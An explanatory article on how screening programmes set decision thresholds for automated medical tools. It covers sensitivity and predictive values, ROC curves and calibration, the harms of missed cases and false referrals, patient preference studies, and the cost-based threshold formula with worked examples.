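# Choosing decision thresholds and risk tiers for automated medical screening tools

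## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An automated medical screening tool is software that takes information about a person, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or blood results, and returns a numerical score. A higher score means that the person's information more closely resembles that of people who turned out to have the disease. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and people who score at or above it get a referral for further tests.

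Any threshold leads to two kinds of error. The tool fails to flag some people who have the disease (missed cases) and flags some who do not (false referrals). For a given tool, lowering the threshold reduces missed cases and increases false referrals, and raising it does the reverse.

Screening programmes often have to choose their own thresholds. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 or older. But as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond overall accuracy*, neither that recommendation nor the WHO's 2025 policy statement sets a universal threshold.

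### Screening is not diagnosis

Screening is for people who feel well. The British government's guide, *NHS screening explained*, compares it to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain are offered a further investigation. According to *Screening*, a page from Scotland's public health observatory, ScotPHO, a diagnostic test is used to establish whether a disease is present in someone who has symptoms or has already screened positive, and doctors decide on treatment from its result. A positive screening result is therefore usually only a reason to do another test.

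The other difference is how few of the people tested are ill. WHO Europe's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) contrasts thousands of people screened with roughly one person examined in a programme that looks only at people with symptoms, and notes that most people who go through screening do not have cancer. Breast screening in England gives a sense of scale. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000. (The true share with cancer must be a little higher, since the programme cannot count the cancers it missed.)

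### How a tool arrives at a score

Developers start with records of people whose disease status they already know, and fit a model to separate the ill from the healthy as well as possible. In the simplest common method, logistic regression, the model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. ADNEX, the example used in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019), works roughly this way. It estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant from the woman's age, a blood marker, the tumour's diameter and six other facts. A neural network that reads X-rays has far more weights and applies them to the image's pixels, but it also produces a single number.

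Some of these numbers are predicted risks, which are meant to be read as probabilities. They are calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 10 percent, about 10 in 100 have the condition. Many scores that run from 0 to 1 look like probabilities but are not calibrated, or were never meant to be.

The same score can mean different things in different tuberculosis products. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, ran 12 commercial products on X-rays from the same 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.5, one product flagged 89.1% of the people with tuberculosis, while two others flagged fewer than half. To flag 80% of them, a programme would have to set the threshold at 0.75 in one product and at 0.05 in another.

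A score can differ from the true probability of disease for several reasons, one of which is how the model was trained. When a disease is rare, developers sometimes rebalance the training data so that the numbers of ill and healthy people are more equal. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested this with logistic regression and found that it did not improve the model's ability to rank people and made the predicted risks far too high. The high predictions are to be expected, since the disease is more common in the rebalanced data than in reality.

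A model's risk estimates can also be too high or too low on average for the population where a clinic uses it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

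The confidence figures that language models print next to medical answers can fail even to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested such figures on multiple-choice questions about medical images. It found that, on the set that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so no choice of threshold could make it useful.

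A screening programme can use a score that ranks people well by risk even if the score is not a probability, because a threshold only has to separate higher scores from lower ones. The programme can choose that threshold by looking at the outcomes at each score among people similar to its own population. However, it cannot treat the score as a person's actual risk unless someone first recalibrates the tool on local data.

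### One tool, two thresholds

In this invented example, a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease, is therefore 1%, close to the rate in English breast screening. The programme is considering two thresholds for its one tool, a low one (A) and a higher one (B). Some programmes use several thresholds at once to sort people into tiers, but this example needs only one at a time.

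| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Cases found (true positives) | 90 | 70 |
| Missed cases (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| False referrals (false positives) | 1,980 | 495 |
| Healthy people not referred (true negatives) | 7,920 | 9,405 |
| Referral rate | 20.7% | 5.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.87% | 99.68% |

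People fall into four groups, according to whether they have the disease and whether the tool flags them. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags (90 of 100 at threshold A). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag (7,920 of 9,900). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (90 of 2,070), and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it (7,920 of 7,930).

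Choosing threshold A over B finds 20 more cases and makes 1,485 more false referrals, or about 74 for each extra case. The average over all 90 cases found at threshold A is 22, so a planner who looked only at that average would badly underestimate how many false referrals come with the last 20 cases. Whether 74 is too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table does not show. A formula can turn a judgement about that harm into a threshold.

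The same tool has a sensitivity of 90% or 70% here, depending on the threshold, which its developers may have had no part in choosing. Wynants and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model", and they complain that researchers often report one without giving the threshold. For ADNEX, a threshold of 6% gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%, while raising the threshold to 50% lowers sensitivity to 76% and raises specificity to 90%. A brochure could truthfully advertise ADNEX as having 98% sensitivity or 90% specificity, although neither threshold gives both.

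### What a positive result means when the disease is rare

At threshold A, only about one in 23 referred people has the disease, even though the tool catches 90% of cases. The reason is the size of the healthy group. A fifth of 9,900 people is a crowd, and the 90 true cases disappear into it. Bayes' rule expresses the same thing for any prevalence:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{prevalence}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{prevalence}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{prevalence})\times(1-\text{specificity})}$$

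For threshold A this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.198), or 4.3%.

Doctors often get this wrong. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a similar problem about breast cancer wrong. It attributes such failures mainly to two linked mistakes, confusing sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignoring how rare the disease is. A doctor who made the first mistake at threshold A would tell a patient that the chance of disease was 90%. Counting people instead of multiplying percentages helps, which is why the example above uses 10,000 people. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* credits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage with showing this benefit in 1995.

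Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, so a figure from one population can be useless in another. A third of the people in the South African X-ray study had tuberculosis, because the researchers chose two people without it for each person with it. One of the better products, Lunit, had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 67.7% at a threshold of 0.07, which gives a positive predictive value of about 58% in the study sample. Qin and colleagues also modelled a population of 9,000 with a prevalence of 2%, where the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 5%. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, but they often do not.

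ADNEX is at the other extreme. Doctors use it on women who already have an ovarian tumour, so the setting is closer to diagnosis than to screening. In a validation study of 894 women, 49% of the tumours were malignant. A threshold of 10% flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so the positive predictive value was 72% even though the specificity was only 64%. Threshold B in the invented example has a much higher specificity, 95%, but a positive predictive value of 12.4%.

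Negative predictive value, by contrast, looks good whenever a disease is rare, whatever the tool does. It is 99.87% at threshold A and 99.68% at threshold B, but a person picked at random from this population, without any test, has a 99% chance of being free of the disease. It is more informative to report that one unflagged person in 793 has the disease at threshold A, and about one in 315 at threshold B.

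### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity (the share of healthy people whom the tool flags) at every possible threshold, including A and B. As the threshold falls from a level where the tool flags nobody to one where it flags everybody, the curve climbs from the bottom left corner to the top right. Threshold B lies at 5% across and 70% up, and threshold A at 20% across and 90% up. A tool that ranked people at random would produce a straight diagonal line.

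The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all this in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the two corners and the points for A and B with straight lines gives the invented tool an AUC of about 0.90, so it scores the ill person higher in about nine in ten of the 990,000 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy person.

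The AUC of 0.90 describes the whole curve, so it is the same whether the programme sets its threshold at A, at B or anywhere else. It therefore does not indicate which threshold to use, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes in its tutorial. The AUC also does not depend on the scale of the scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) imagine dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. Even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUC would not change.

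Real products with nearly equal AUCs can also require very different thresholds. In the South African study, Lunit had an AUC of 0.902 and another product, Nexus, had 0.897. Reaching a sensitivity of about 90% took a threshold of 0.07 with Lunit and 0.48 with Nexus. At those thresholds, their specificities were also close, at 67.7% and 67.1%. But a clinic that switched from Nexus to Lunit and kept its old threshold would miss many more cases, and it could not have predicted this from the AUCs.

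Labels such as "good" or "excellent" for an AUC above 0.8 or 0.9 add to the confusion. They have no scientific basis, according to White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*. They collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found suspiciously many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Some researchers seem to rework their analysis until the AUC qualifies for a better label.

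Researchers disagree about how useful the ROC curve is. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that no known use of it coherently informs clinical decisions. On this view, the right treatment depends on the patient's probability of disease given what the doctor can observe, whereas sensitivity and specificity describe groups whose disease status is already known. Van Calster and colleagues, who are less critical, recommend reporting the AUC as a measure of ranking, but they hold that no AUC value marks the point above which a model is useful, and they find that the plotted curve adds little.

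The stricter view seems right for a doctor who has one patient and a well-calibrated risk estimate, but it goes too far for a screening programme, especially when the tool's scores are not probabilities. A planner needs the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold, to forecast 90 cases found and 1,980 false referrals.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of people the tool classifies correctly, is the most intuitive measure but probably the worst one for screening. In the invented example, threshold A classifies 8,010 of 10,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 80.1%, and threshold B reaches 94.8%. Referring nobody would reach 99%, even though it would miss everyone who has the condition.

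*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that points of equal accuracy on an ROC plot lie on straight lines whose slope is the ratio of healthy to ill people. Here that ratio is 99, so flagging one more percentage point of the healthy group would have to raise sensitivity by 99 percentage points to keep accuracy the same. No realistic tool can do that over more than a very small part of the curve.

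*RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI models that interpret radiology images, reports on a model trained on far more negative than positive examples. The model correctly classified 96.45% of the negatives but only 30.38% of the positives. Because most of the data was negative, its overall accuracy could still look respectable even though it missed about seven in ten positives. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false referral as one mistake each, so when 99 people in 100 are healthy, the easiest way to make few mistakes is to refer almost nobody.

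## What a missed case and a false referral cost

In the invented example, moving from threshold B to threshold A finds 20 more cases and adds about 74 false referrals for each extra case found. To decide whether the change is worthwhile, a planner has to write down what happens to people after each of the four possible results and put a value on each outcome. Van Calster and colleagues note that these values may vary with the patient, the health system and even the clinician.

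Correctly not referring a healthy person costs little beyond the test. A missed case delays diagnosis, and a false referral leads to unnecessary tests for a healthy person. Finding a case also has costs, because treatment can do harm and some people die despite it. Wynants and colleagues therefore define the benefit of finding a case as the cost of missing it minus the cost of finding it. Even for a severe disease, the benefit is zero if people fare equally badly whether or not it is found.

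### Missed cases

Most of the harm of a missed case comes from delay. The length of the delay depends on how fast the disease grows and how soon the next screening round comes. The person may also take the result as an all-clear and ignore symptoms (false reassurance).

The Dutch breast screening programme invites women aged 50 to 75 every two years. In *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues (2025) studied 901,133 screening examinations from 1999 to 2019. When a woman was later diagnosed with cancer, radiologists reviewed her previous mammogram and judged whether it had warranted a referral. They found 1,337 missed cancers. About three-quarters of these were found at the next screening round, and the rest between rounds.

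| | Found by screening without delay | Missed, then found at the next round | Missed, then surfaced between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,427 | 992 | 345 |
| Invasive tumours larger than 20 mm | 19.3% | 23.2% | 58.6% |
| Mastectomy | 17.2% | 19.3% | 42.6% |
| Alive after five years | 93.9% | 93.8% | 86.9% |

Finding a missed cancer at the next screening round usually made up for the miss, although tumours were somewhat larger and slightly more women had mastectomies. Women whose cancers surfaced before that round did much worse.

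The miss alone doesn't explain these differences. Fast-growing cancers tend to surface between rounds, which leaves the slower ones for the next round. The equal survival in the first two columns therefore doesn't prove that delay is harmless, and the poor survival in the last column partly reflects the kind of tumour. Five-year survival was about as poor (87.8%) among women whose cancers surfaced between rounds but had not been detectable on the earlier mammogram. The survival figures include deaths from any cause. The reviewing radiologists knew that every woman had cancer, which probably made them more willing to call something a miss.

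Defining a miss also involves a value judgement. Duijm and colleagues did not count faint abnormalities with about a 0.5% chance of being cancer as misses, because Dutch radiologists do not refer women for them. Referring all such women would mean about 199 false referrals for each cancer found, which the Dutch programme evidently considers too many.

False reassurance is harder to measure. *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* examined a blood test for ovarian cancer in women who already had symptoms. Women with cancer but a normal result waited longer for their diagnosis, yet most of their cancers were still early-stage. A long delay doesn't always mean a bad outcome, perhaps because the cancers a test misses are often less advanced.

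All this assumes that people will be screened again. A one-off X-ray survey for tuberculosis has no later round to catch the cases it misses, and people with untreated tuberculosis can infect others.

### False referrals

The physical harm of a false referral comes mainly from invasive tests. *Rates of Downstream Procedures and Complications Associated With Lung Cancer Screening* (Rendle, Saia and colleagues, 2024) draws on the records of 9,266 people who had a first screening CT scan in five US health systems. The scan showed an abnormality in 1,472 people, of whom 140 were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year, which is nearly ten false positives for each cancer. Among people who had an invasive procedure after an abnormal scan, 30.6% had a complication, and 20.6% had a major one.

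Those percentages don't measure the risk from a false referral, because they include people who had cancer and presumably had more extensive procedures. In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American trial, the comparable figure for any complication was 17.7%. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* also gives the trial's figures for false positives alone, which work out to about one significant complication for every 40 invasive procedures. *Updated Analysis of Complication Rates Associated With Invasive Diagnostic Procedures*, which used insurance claims and counted complications for only three months, found a complication rate of 16.6%, with most complications minor or intermediate.

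Most false referrals never lead to an invasive procedure, but the share that do varies greatly between diseases. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimated the yearly harm from lung screening to Americans who turn out not to have cancer, assuming 14.4% participation. The last two rows below are calculated from its totals.

| | Lung | Breast | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
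| False positives | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Invasive procedures | 260,000 | 33,000 | 420,000 |
| Complications | 1,000 | 500 | 3,200 |
| Procedures per 1,000 false positives | 79 | 10 | 200 |
| Complications per 100,000 false positives | 30 | 15 | 152 |

By this estimate, a false positive in colorectal screening is ten times as likely to lead to a complication as one in breast screening. The colorectal procedures remove polyps, which many patients would consider a benefit because some polyps turn into cancer. By the figures in the lung column, only 0.4% of invasive procedures lead to a complication. Published rates for what seems to be the same harm therefore range from under 1% to over 30%, depending on which patients researchers include, how long they follow them and what they count as a complication.

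Anxiety is a much more common harm, but researchers disagree about how long it lasts. *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that anxiety and distress rose for about two weeks to a month after screening, especially after a false positive or unclear result, but found no long-term effects. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes European studies that did find long-term effects and an American study that found only a brief rise in anxiety. This may be because the European researchers asked specifically about the consequences of breast screening, while the Americans asked six questions about anxiety in general. A woman can be calm most of the time and still dread her next mammogram. The same review cites British evidence that distress about breast cancer can last up to three years and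 is worse after more invasive tests. It seems reasonable to assume that most people will be distressed for a few weeks and a minority for longer, particularly after a biopsy.

A false referral also takes up an appointment. Wynants and colleagues point out that this delays treatment for people who need it where waiting lists are long, so the same error does more harm in a crowded health system.

Finally, a false alarm can put people off screening. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) is a cohort study of 3.5 million mammograms from about a million American women aged 40 to 73. After a true negative result, 76.9% of women returned for screening within 9 to 30 months. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity and several other factors, and found these differences after a false positive:

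| What the false positive led to | Change in the share returning |
|---|---|
| Extra images only | −1.9 percentage points |
| Recommendation for a biopsy | −10.0 percentage points |
| Recommendation for a repeat check after a short interval | −15.9 percentage points |

The repeat check, usually at six months, discouraged more women from returning than the biopsy did, perhaps because a biopsy settles the matter without months of waiting. According to the National Cancer Institute, only 56% of women returned after two recommendations in a row for a repeat check. Some of the others may have gone to clinics outside the study, so the real drop could be smaller.

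The effect of a false positive on later attendance also differs between populations. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites other data in which a false positive reduced later attendance by only about 3%, although the women who stayed away had three times the odds of a cancer appearing between rounds. Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues (2021) found that 80.2% of 4,847 women in Bologna with a false positive attended the next round (*Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result*).

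Some false referrals lead to missed cases because the women skip later screening. As a rough estimate, suppose that 1,000 women have a false positive that leads to a biopsy, and that 100 of them skip the next round because of it. Dutch screening found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 repeat examinations, so screening would have found about 0.6 cancers among these 100 women. That is about one late diagnosis for every 1,600 false referrals. If the lower threshold produces 74 false referrals for each extra case it finds, these late diagnoses would cancel about 5% of its gain. The true figure may be higher, since women with a false positive have an above-average risk of breast cancer.

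### Overdiagnosis and the value of finding a case

Finding a case early helps only if early treatment leads to a better outcome than later treatment. It cannot help people whose disease would never have harmed them, and finding such a disease is called overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed person counts as a true positive and raises the tool's measured sensitivity, but gets the side effects of treatment and none of the benefit.

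Nobody can tell which individual patients are overdiagnosed, but researchers can estimate their number in a trial by comparing cancer counts in the screened and unscreened groups. At first the screened group has more cancers, because screening brings diagnoses forward. The gap narrows over the years as more cancers are diagnosed in the unscreened group, and any excess that remains is overdiagnosis. Stopping the count too early therefore makes overdiagnosis look more common than it is. *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk* reports that an early estimate of overdiagnosis in the NLST was as high as 18.5% of cancers, but fell to about 3% with longer follow-up. In NELSON, another lung screening trial, the upper estimate ranged from 8.9% to 19.7%, depending on the length of follow-up.

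If *d* is the share of found cases that are overdiagnosed, *B* the benefit of finding a case that matters and *H* the harm of treating one that does not, the average value of a found case is

$$V=(1-d)B-dH$$

Suppose one false referral does 1 unit of harm, *B* is 100 units and *H* is 30 (all invented values). If 3% of found cases are overdiagnosed, a found case is worth 96 units on average, so a planner should accept up to 96 false referrals to find one. If 18.5% are overdiagnosed, it is worth only 76. In the invented screening programme, the lower threshold adds 74 false referrals for each extra case found, so it would be clearly worthwhile at the first rate and barely worthwhile at the second.

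The extra cases found by lowering a threshold may also be less useful to detect than the others. If they come from smaller or fainter abnormalities, more of them could be overdiagnosed, or could be cancers that the next screening round would have caught in time. Duijm and colleagues expect AI to reduce missed cancers but warn that it could add to overdiagnosis. A planner therefore needs to know what kinds of cases the lower threshold adds, as well as how many.

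### Asking people what they would accept

The quickest way to get a value is to ask clinicians how many false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. For ovarian tumours, guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this means accepting up to nine women who have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman who has it for a malignant one. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for a lower and an upper limit, since few people can defend a single number.

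Health economists usually value each outcome separately. In a time trade-off, for example, they ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. Someone who answers eight gives that condition a value of 0.8. Multiplying these values by the years people spend in each condition gives quality-adjusted life years, which put death, illness and the side effects of treatment on one scale.

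In a third method, the discrete choice experiment, people choose between imaginary screening tests, and researchers infer their priorities from the choices. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with 72 patients and 50 health professionals in Britain. Participants chose between a standard CT scan for bowel cancer and an enhanced one that found 95% of cancers instead of 85%, or one extra cancer per 5,000 people. The enhanced scan also produced up to 4,250 extra false positives, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy.

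| Median number of extra false positives accepted | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Per extra person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

The patients' figure for cancer was the highest the study offered, and 27 of the 72 patients, compared with 3 of the 50 professionals, would not give up the extra sensitivity however many unnecessary colonoscopies it led to. It is hard to know how literally to take these answers. The researchers had told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would mean eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found. At that point the scan would flag 90% of people without cancer, and a programme might as well offer everyone a colonoscopy without the scan. When the researchers stressed the harms again, about a third of the people who had refused any trade changed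 their minds.

A larger and more recent experiment suggests that many people do not weigh harms against benefits. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between two screening programmes and no screening. The researchers described the results of a lifetime of screening for 1,000 people, including deaths prevented, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnoses. About two-thirds of participants belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms. Overdiagnosis had little effect on people's choices, possibly because they did not understand it. Most participants found the task difficult, and the researchers did not test their understanding.

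The weights in the researchers' statistical model imply that participants, on average, treated one missed cancer as about as bad as ten false positives, and one cancer death as about as bad as 140. The first figure is low partly because the survey listed deaths separately, so a missed cancer meant only the delay and the false reassurance. But even 140 is a thirtieth of the number of false positives that Boone's median patient accepted to find one extra cancer that treatment might not cure. One likely reason is that the two studies showed people different ranges, and people may judge what is a lot from the numbers they see. Dennison and colleagues never showed more than 500 false positives per 1,000 people, while Boone and colleagues went up to 4,250 per 5,000 for a single extra cancer.

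A planner therefore cannot take an exchange rate straight from a survey, but the direction of the answers is more dependable. Patients and professionals both consider a missed cancer much worse than a false positive, and in Boone's study patients felt this more strongly. Doctors can also misjudge what their patients want. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* mentions a colorectal screening study in which doctors tended to expect patients to turn down screening that the patients wanted.

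### Whose values should count

Boone and colleagues discuss whether clinicians or society should decide how to weigh missed cases against false referrals, but don't choose between them. Clinicians know most about what tests lead to, while society's members take the tests and pay for them. Wynants and colleagues hold that patients' views ultimately matter more.

In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to any threshold built into a diagnostic tool. Patients differ in how they feel about false positives and false negatives, so a fixed threshold imposes one attitude on all of them. Creel told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that AI should be flexible enough to fit each patient's view of risk.

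This is persuasive for a patient discussing a calibrated risk estimate with a doctor. It is harder to apply to mass screening, where a programme must decide whom to refer before anyone has asked them what they want. Granting one person's wish for a very low threshold also uses appointments that others need. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, draw a similar distinction between a clinician seeking the best treatment for one patient and a panel writing guidelines for a population. They add that guidelines commonly apply one threshold to everybody, even though the best threshold can vary with patient characteristics.

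Dennison and colleagues put the main responsibility on policymakers, because most people will accept an invitation to screening without weighing its benefits and harms. That seems right for setting the programme's threshold. Patients should still have a say in how policymakers value the outcomes, and each person can decline screening or follow-up tests.

Every referral also uses money that could have treated someone else, and choosing a threshold without regard to cost amounts to assuming that this money has no other use. Wynants and colleagues explain that a full economic analysis would count costs to all of society, including lost work, and would need a figure for how much society is willing to pay for better health.

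Asking people for that figure can produce sums that no health service with a fixed budget could routinely pay. In Boone's study, the median patient would pay between £201 and £500 for the scan with 10 points more sensitivity and no extra false positives. Because 5,000 people would have to pay this to find one extra cancer, it amounts to between £1 million and £2.5 million per cancer. The professionals' median answer was £101 to £200, or between £0.5 million and £1 million per cancer, although their household incomes were higher. A sensible compromise is to work out the threshold from the health consequences first, then show how far costs would move it, so that the public can see how much of the final threshold comes from medical judgement and how much from the budget.

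## Working out a threshold from the costs

Once a planner has put values on the four possible results, a short formula turns them into a threshold. The formula uses the harm of a false referral, *H*, which is how much worse off a referral leaves a healthy person, and the benefit of finding a case, *B*, which is how much better off a referral leaves an ill person. Any unit will do, provided that *H* and *B* use the same one.

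### The rule

Suppose a person has a probability *p* of having the disease. A referral then has a probability *p* of bringing the benefit *B* and a probability 1 − *p* of doing the harm *H*. It is worthwhile on average when

$$pB>(1-p)H$$

In other words, the odds of disease, *p*/(1 − *p*), must be greater than *H*/*B*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

$$t=\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If finding one case is worth nine false referrals, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

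The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of benefit to harm that an existing threshold implies. American guidance on preventing breast cancer recommends some form of preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk is above 1.7%. That threshold is right only if the benefit of treating a woman who would otherwise get cancer is about 58 times the harm of treating one who would not. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of the 1.7% in the guidance.

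The formula is credited to two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, who published it in 1975, and computer scientists derived it again in 2001. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which leads to two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

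The lower threshold is the one that matters in screening, because doctors rarely treat anyone on a screening score alone. It has to account for the follow-up test's errors. For example, if *B* is 80 and *H* is 5, the threshold is 5.9%. If the follow-up test finds only 90% of the cases that reach it, *B* falls to 72 and the threshold rises to 6.5%.

The rule works only with calibrated risks, because *p* must be a true probability. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that when a tool predicts a future event that doctors hope to prevent, such as a blood clot, the calculation can count the event twice, once as the disease and once as its consequence. In such cases, they set the threshold by dividing the risk of harm from the treatment by the share of events that the treatment prevents. A drug that causes a serious bleed in 1% of patients and prevents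 half of all clots would have a threshold of 2% if a bleed is as bad as a clot. For a patient who considers a bleed half as bad, the threshold would be 1%.

The original formula gives the same 2% if *B* is the drug's benefit minus its harm. For a patient who would otherwise have a clot, the drug has a 50% chance of preventing it and a 1% chance of causing a bleed, so *B* is 50 − 1 = 49, *H* is 1 and the threshold is 1/50.

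### The ovarian tumour example

Wynants and colleagues worked out a threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measured the cost of each result as the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill:

| Result | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 95 | Late diagnosis, and surgery outside a specialist cancer unit |
| Cancer found | 15 | Some women do badly despite early treatment, and the treatment itself does harm |
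| False positive | 5 | Complications of surgery on a benign tumour |
| Benign tumour left alone | 0 | The ultrasound scan is very safe |

The benefit of finding a cancer is 95 − 15, or 80, and the harm of a false positive is 5. The threshold is therefore 5/85, or about 6%, and finding one cancer is worth 16 false positives.

Two examples show why this works. If a woman with a 10% risk has cancer surgery, her chance of death or severe illness is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.0%. Without the surgery, it is 0.1 × 95% = 9.5%, so she should have it. For a woman with a 3% risk, the chances are 5.3% with surgery and 2.9% without, so she should not have it.

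The costs are rough estimates that treat a death and a serious complication as equally bad. A planner who thought death much worse would need to weight it separately. The threshold also depends as much on the decision as on the model. Wynants and colleagues note that surgery would usually need a higher threshold than an MRI scan, because a needless operation does more harm than a needless scan.

### When the scores are not probabilities

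The formula gives a probability, so a programme can't use it if its tool gives only a ranking. If the programme knows the prevalence, π, it can use the ROC curve instead.

When the programme lowers its threshold slightly, the gain per person screened is *B* × π × the rise in sensitivity. The loss is *H* × (1 − π) × the rise in the share of healthy people flagged. The programme should keep lowering the threshold as long as the gain is larger, which means as long as

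$$\text{slope of the ROC curve}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{H}{B}$$

To find the best threshold on a printed curve, one can draw a line whose slope is the right-hand side of the equation and slide it down from the top left corner until it touches the curve. Real curves are jagged, so the line can touch only the points that stick out furthest. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* calls these points the convex hull. No other threshold can be the best, whatever the costs.

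In the invented programme from the first section, the prevalence is 1%, so (1 − π)/π is 99. Moving from threshold B to the lower threshold A raises sensitivity by 20 percentage points and the share of healthy people flagged by 15, a slope of 1.33. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile if 99 × *H*/*B* is less than 1.33. This means the benefit of finding a case must be more than about 74 times the harm of a false referral, the same figure that came from counting people.

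The slope condition and the formula for *t* are the same rule. The slope of the ROC curve at a score is that score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the score is among ill people as among healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds of disease in the population, π/(1 − π), gives the odds of disease for a person with that score. The slope condition therefore compares a person's odds of disease with *H*/*B*, as before.

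If the costs stay the same, the best threshold for a raw score changes with prevalence, while the best threshold for a calibrated risk does not. If the prevalence in the invented programme were 0.5%, moving from B to A would add about 149 false referrals for each extra case instead of 74.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts cases found and false positives on one scale. Among *n* people,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{cases found}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\text{false positives}\right)$$

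The weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is the odds of the threshold, which equals *H*/*B*. With the ADNEX costs it is 1/16.

In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, 410 of every 1,000 tumours (41%) were malignant. At a threshold of 6%, ADNEX finds 402 of the 410 cancers and gives 230 false positives. At this threshold, about 16 false positives offset one cancer found, so the 230 false positives offset about 14. Subtracting these from the cancers found leaves 387 per 1,000 women, a net benefit of 0.387.

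The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, always counting one cancer found as worth 16 false positives. Every column after the second is calculated from the published sensitivities, specificities and costs.

| Who has cancer surgery | Sensitivity / specificity | Cancers missed per 1,000 women | False positives per 1,000 | Deaths and severe illness per 1,000 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
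| Everyone | 100% / 0% | 0 | 590 | 91 | 0.373 |
| Risk of 6% or more | 98% / 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 | 0.387 |
| Risk of 10% or more | 97% / 70% | 12 | 177 | 80 | 0.387 |
| Risk of 20% or more | 93% / 80% | 29 | 118 | 90 | 0.374 |
| Risk of 31% or more | 88% / 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 | 0.355 |
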